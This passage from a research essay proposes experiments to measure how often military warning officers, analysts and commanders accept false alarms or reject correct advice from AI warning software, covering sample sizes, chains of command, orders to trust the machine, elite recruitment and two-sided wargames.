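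Planting extra errors among ordinary cases has the same drawback. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, but some students also saw 50 extra displays that all had one, which raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making Ts seem more common. Planted machine errors could make officers more watchful than they would be in a real warning centre. Very obvious errors might make officers even warier of the machine, since *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy.

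Another shortcut is to test machines that are wrong in 20%, 10% and 5% of cases and project the trend down to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became more reluctant to report a target as targets became rarer, in a roughly straight-line trend. But few of the studies tested targets that appeared in less than 1% of cases, and smaller studies found larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished.

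They found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of rarity with students, who are easy to recruit, and estimate the general level of b with a smaller sample of officers. This assumes that officers respond to rarity as students do, which the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove.

An experiment should also give officers the feedback they would get at work. An officer who labels drone footage may never learn whether most labels were right, while a warning officer finds out fairly soon that no missile has landed. People who learned after every display whether they had been right became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who got no feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratories may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to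 see the rare category where it wasn't.

### Refusing right advice and missing what the machine misses

The right-advice rejection rate, a, is easier to measure because a good machine gives plenty of right advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that a participant who didn't switch to correct advice may have been confident in their first answer without distrusting the machine. They suggest letting people actively dismiss a recommendation, or measuring their trust before and after it. In a warning task, an officer could see an alert with the data behind it and either pass it on or dismiss it. A comparison group that sees the data without the alert would show how many real attacks officers dismiss anyway.

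Researchers should also vary the machine's accuracy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites earlier research showing that people rely on a machine more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. If this is true of warnings, officers would still reject too much correct advice from very accurate software.

Omission errors need a different task because nothing prompts the officer to decide. Participants could watch a screen of incoming data for an hour while software raises alerts, and at some point an attack would appear in the data without an alert. The West Point design had rounds without advice, but the instructions explained that the participant's team could not be reached. This is different from a system giving no alert when it normally would have.

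The experiments need a group that works without software, because people miss rare events even on their own. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer. The software's effect is only the additional misses in the group that uses it. About 15 people per group would be enough to detect a gap as large as Skitka's, 59% versus 97%, but detecting a gap of 85% versus 95% would take about 140 per group.

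### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Suppose that 40 teams of three each receive one false alarm, and every member judges it separately, even if a colleague would have stopped it. If each reviewer accepts 18% of false alarms and their errors are independent, the chance that two or more of the 40 alarms get past all three members of a team is only 2%. If one alarm in ten is very convincing, as in the earlier example, that chance is 80%. A study with 120 people could therefore give good evidence of whether reviewers' errors overlap. It would need 40 different alarms, because if every team saw the same one, the result would depend on how convincing that alarm was.

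A second set of teams could work as a chain of command, with a sergeant reporting to a captain and the captain to a colonel. If more false alarms got through than in the first set, it would mean that seeing a subordinate's conclusion makes senior officers less careful. In a third set, each member could have a different sensor, to test whether separate equipment keeps their errors independent. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* is a precedent for comparing hierarchies with groups of equals, though not for passing reports up a chain.

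### Orders to trust the machine

Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test what happens when procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers could randomly give officers one of three orders: to use their own judgment, to treat the software's label as correct unless another source contradicts it, or to confirm every label with another source. If each officer saw one false alarm, about 92 officers per group would be enough to detect a doubling of b from 18% to 36%.

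The experiments should ask officers how likely they think an attack is before they decide whether to pass the warning on. An officer who puts the chance at 20% but passes the warning on because of the order is obeying, while one who puts it at 95% believes the machine.

People's beliefs and actions can differ even without an order. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings. But noticing an error hardly affected whether they changed their own ratings. They changed 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

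Recording what officers look at would also help explain their mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent while researchers tracked their actions and eye movements. Participants were often very confident when they missed hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks. Others found evidence of a defect but misread it, and a reminder to check would not help them.

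A related study could test whether the colonels who write doctrine trust machines too much. Each colonel would read an accurate report of the software's test results and the harm each kind of mistake would do, then choose one of the three orders. The researchers would know which order was best and could compare it with each colonel's choice.

### One full study

A single large study could measure several of these quantities. Instead of working in live teams, junior participants would write their reports first, and more senior participants would work from those reports in later sessions. One colonel could then review reports from several sergeants, which would require less time from the people who are hardest to recruit.

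The study would need 780 participants: 540 sergeants and lieutenants to play watch officers, 120 captains and majors to play intelligence analysts, 60 colonels to play theatre commanders, and 60 serving or retired generals, diplomats and senior officials to play national leaders. That is less than half the number of Israeli personnel who took part in *Black Box Warfare*.

Researchers would randomly assign watch officers, within each rank and country, to three equal groups. The first would get advice from software. The second would get the same advice in the same words, described as the work of a human analyst with the same track record as the software. The third would see only the sensor data. Only the two groups with advice would send reports up the chain of command.

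**Task and correct answers.** Each watch officer would review 100 separate incidents in an invented crisis, and six of the incidents would be attacks. The adviser would correctly report five attacks, miss one and raise one false alarm, so it would be right 98% of the time. Five of its six alerts (83%) would be real, the same share as in the earlier crisis example. Both errors would come in the last 25 incidents, after the adviser had built up a good record. The data would always contain enough evidence to catch an error, such as a second radar that shows nothing. In a pilot study, experts with unlimited time would have to get nearly every incident right, and researchers would replace any incident the experts couldn't solve.

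Watch officers would have 30 seconds for each incident, and everyone above them would have two minutes for each report. A warning would therefore take up to six and a half minutes to get from the watch officer to the leader's decision.

Researchers would record whether watch officers opened the second radar's data, how likely they thought an attack was, whether they passed a warning on and what they wrote. Leaders would estimate how likely an attack was and then choose whether to wait, put forces on alert or strike. They would know the penalty for each mistake, so each report would have a best response. Comparing the sergeant's wording with the leader's estimate would show whether doubt disappears as reports move up the chain of command.

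Before collecting data, the researchers would publish an analysis plan. Its one main comparison would be the share of false alarms that watch officers pass on when software advises them versus when a human does. The plan would also list the secondary comparisons, the correction for testing several of them, and the rules for excluding participants.

With 180 watch officers per group and one false alarm each, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 8.3% versus 18.2%. If it found no difference, the margin of error would still be about seven percentage points either way, so it could miss a small preference for machines or humans.

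The results further up the chain should be easier to interpret. With watch officers, analysts and commanders each accepting 18% of false alarms, about one of the 180 false alarms would reach a leader if their errors were independent, about 13 if one alarm in ten were very convincing, and about 32 if their errors were fully shared. The five real alerts per watch officer would also give an estimate of a to within about three points.

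The main weakness of a relay is that participants cannot question the person who passed them a report. Giving the same task to a few dozen teams whose members can talk to each other could show whether conversation catches errors or spreads them, as it did on the USS Vincennes.

### Who should take part?

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, mid-career and senior officers, and other branches of the military. Sergeants and petty officers matter most for estimating b because they often sit at the consoles, as they did on the Vincennes. Senior officers matter more for how errors combine and for the orders everyone else follows.

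Researchers often use students or the public because senior people are scarce, and the evidence on whether they are good substitutes is mixed. Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental effects tested on both elites and ordinary people, and found that only 19 differed significantly between the groups. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022) pointed out in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, which would make the groups look alike. Of the 28 effects that were clear among the public, 12 (43%) were significantly different among elites.

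The 43% may be too high. Effects chosen because they were significant for the public tend to be ones that chance exaggerated in that group, which makes the gap with elites look wider. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, and neither is low enough to justify substituting students for colonels without a check, such as giving both groups the same task.

Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) reports that elites were more willing to take part if they were sure of anonymity, knew that an ethics board had approved the study and understood how it would benefit them. Anonymity is especially important when the study might show that an officer would have started a war. A private report on how well officers judged the software's advice could be a useful benefit. The West Point cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for a survey that took about 12 minutes,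 but a colonel will want a stronger incentive to take part in a study that lasts an afternoon.

Meeting elites in person may matter less than researchers expect. Guntermann and Lenz found that the gap between elites and the public was about the same in studies that met elites in person as in those that didn't. Researchers could therefore run the experiment online to reach officers at distant bases, as long as someone confirmed who was answering.

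The biggest gap in the samples is in the countries they cover. Most of the military evidence comes from the United States and Israel, with one small Australian experiment. Lushenko cites a survey of senior British officers, but it measured their attitudes to AI, not whether they followed its advice. Researchers could probably run the full study in several NATO countries, and perhaps in India or South Korea. They are unlikely to get access to Russian or Chinese warning officers, but modelling a crisis between nuclear powers requires values of b for both sides. If b were similar across very different armed forces, modellers could reasonably guess that the same value applies to Russia and China, but if it varied widely, they would have to try a range.

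### How would an opponent react?

Measuring the opponent's reaction requires a game with two sides. Lin-Greenberg gave all the players in his drone wargame a fixed scenario because referees who decide outcomes between competing teams can bias the result. He acknowledged that this made the game less realistic. In a two-sided version, the researchers could avoid most of this bias by writing down the consequences of every move in advance. The rules should not reward escalation for its own sake, which the rules in Payne's games did.

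The researchers would tell both teams in half the games that each side relies on software for its warnings, and in the other half that each relies on human analysts. Each team would first make an opening demand, which would test the prediction that a rival asks for less when it knows the other side depends on machines. In every game, the researchers would play one side's theatre commander and move the same aircraft on the same turn after a false alarm. The opposing team would see only the move, estimate how likely it was to be deliberate, and choose a response.

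Each game counts as one observation, as in Lin-Greenberg's study, because players on a team influence each other. If 60% of teams go on alert when they think humans were responsible for the move, and 30% do when they think software was, about 40 games per group would be enough to detect the difference. With three players on each side, both groups together would need 480 people, whereas Lin-Greenberg's seven games used 28. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take almost 400 games per group, which is unrealistic with officers. Researchers could look for small effects by having pairs of students play online, then use the games with officers to find out the reasoning behind those effects.

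Invented countries would let officers take part without revealing classified information, which is why Lin-Greenberg used them. But players may bring stronger beliefs to a game about Russia or China, including beliefs about how good that country's software is. A few games with real countries could test whether they do.

### Can a laboratory say anything about a nuclear crisis?

Researchers cannot make people in an experiment believe that their next decision might kill millions, and they should not try. Fear might make an officer check more carefully, or it might narrow the officer's attention to the alert. Participants also know that exercises and experiments usually include an attack, so they may be readier to believe a warning than they would be during a routine shift. Thomas Schelling, who planned many wargames for the US government, thought that the scenario almost inevitably starts to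 seem real to the players. That is a reason to take games seriously, but even an absorbed player knows that the game will soon end.

This objection applies more strongly to using a laboratory value of b for a nuclear crisis than to comparing conditions. If officers who share one screen make many more of the same mistakes than officers with separate sensors, it isn't obvious why fear would reverse that difference. Researchers can also test how much realism matters by running the same task at a desk, in a simulator and at the end of a night shift. If b barely changed, the laboratory value would be more believable. If b rose steadily with stress, modellers would know which way to adjust it, but not by how much.

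Real nuclear false alarms can't replace experiments, because two cases are too few to rule out that officers accept most false warnings. Officers rejected the warnings of 1979 and 1983, but even if they accepted 78% of such warnings, they would still reject two in a row about 5% of the time.

Simulators can add fatigue, noise and boredom. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examines how fatigue affects people's performance, and their judgment of that performance, when they search for undersea threats with software that highlights suspicious areas. A similar study of missile warnings could place the only false alarm in the sixth hour of a shift.

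Military exercises involve real staffs, with their own habits and loyalties. Organisers could randomly choose half the command posts to receive a wrong assessment from their software and give the other half the same assessment from a human analyst. Each exercise would provide only a few observations, so armed forces would have to use the same design for years and combine the results.

System logs could provide far more cases. If a targeting system records each label, how long someone looked at it and what they decided, auditors can take a random sample and establish which labels were wrong. If 5% were wrong, a sample of 3,600 labels would contain about 180 errors. The audit would measure b under real working conditions, but it couldn't identify the cause, because experienced officers may get the hardest cases. Armed forces might also refuse to publish the results. Auditors could learn little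 about nuclear warnings from logs of routine labels, because nuclear warnings are much rarer.

Airports already mix planted tests into real work. Becker and colleagues describe a system used in many countries that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately that the weapon was fake, and those who miss too many must retrain. An army could similarly plant wrong labels in archived drone footage. It should not plant false attacks in a live warning system, given the false alarms of 1962 and 1979.

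### Which results would change the predictions?

Some findings would only make the model's numbers more precise. These would change what it predicts:

| Finding | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|
| Far more false alarms get past three reviewers than independent errors would allow | Extra reviewers add little safety, and a leader who thinks they are independent will believe too many reports |
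| b more than doubles when false alarms become ten times rarer | With three independent reviewers, better software can produce more false reports |
| Officers accept wrong advice from human analysts just as often | The chain still matters, but replacing software with analysts would not lower b |
| Orders affect b much more than rank or training does | Governments partly choose their own risk, and a rival that learns the orders can estimate it |
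| Leaders ask whether reports came from the same software, and discount them if so | Shared errors cause fewer mistaken wars than the illustration suggests |
| Rivals react to a move in the same way whether software or humans gave the warning | A false alarm can provoke a rival as much as a deliberate threat |

The second result depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap. With three independent reviewers, b has to rise only about 2.2 times to cancel a tenfold fall in false alarms. If the reviewers share all their errors, b would have to rise tenfold, which is impossible if it starts at 18%, so better software would always reduce false reports.
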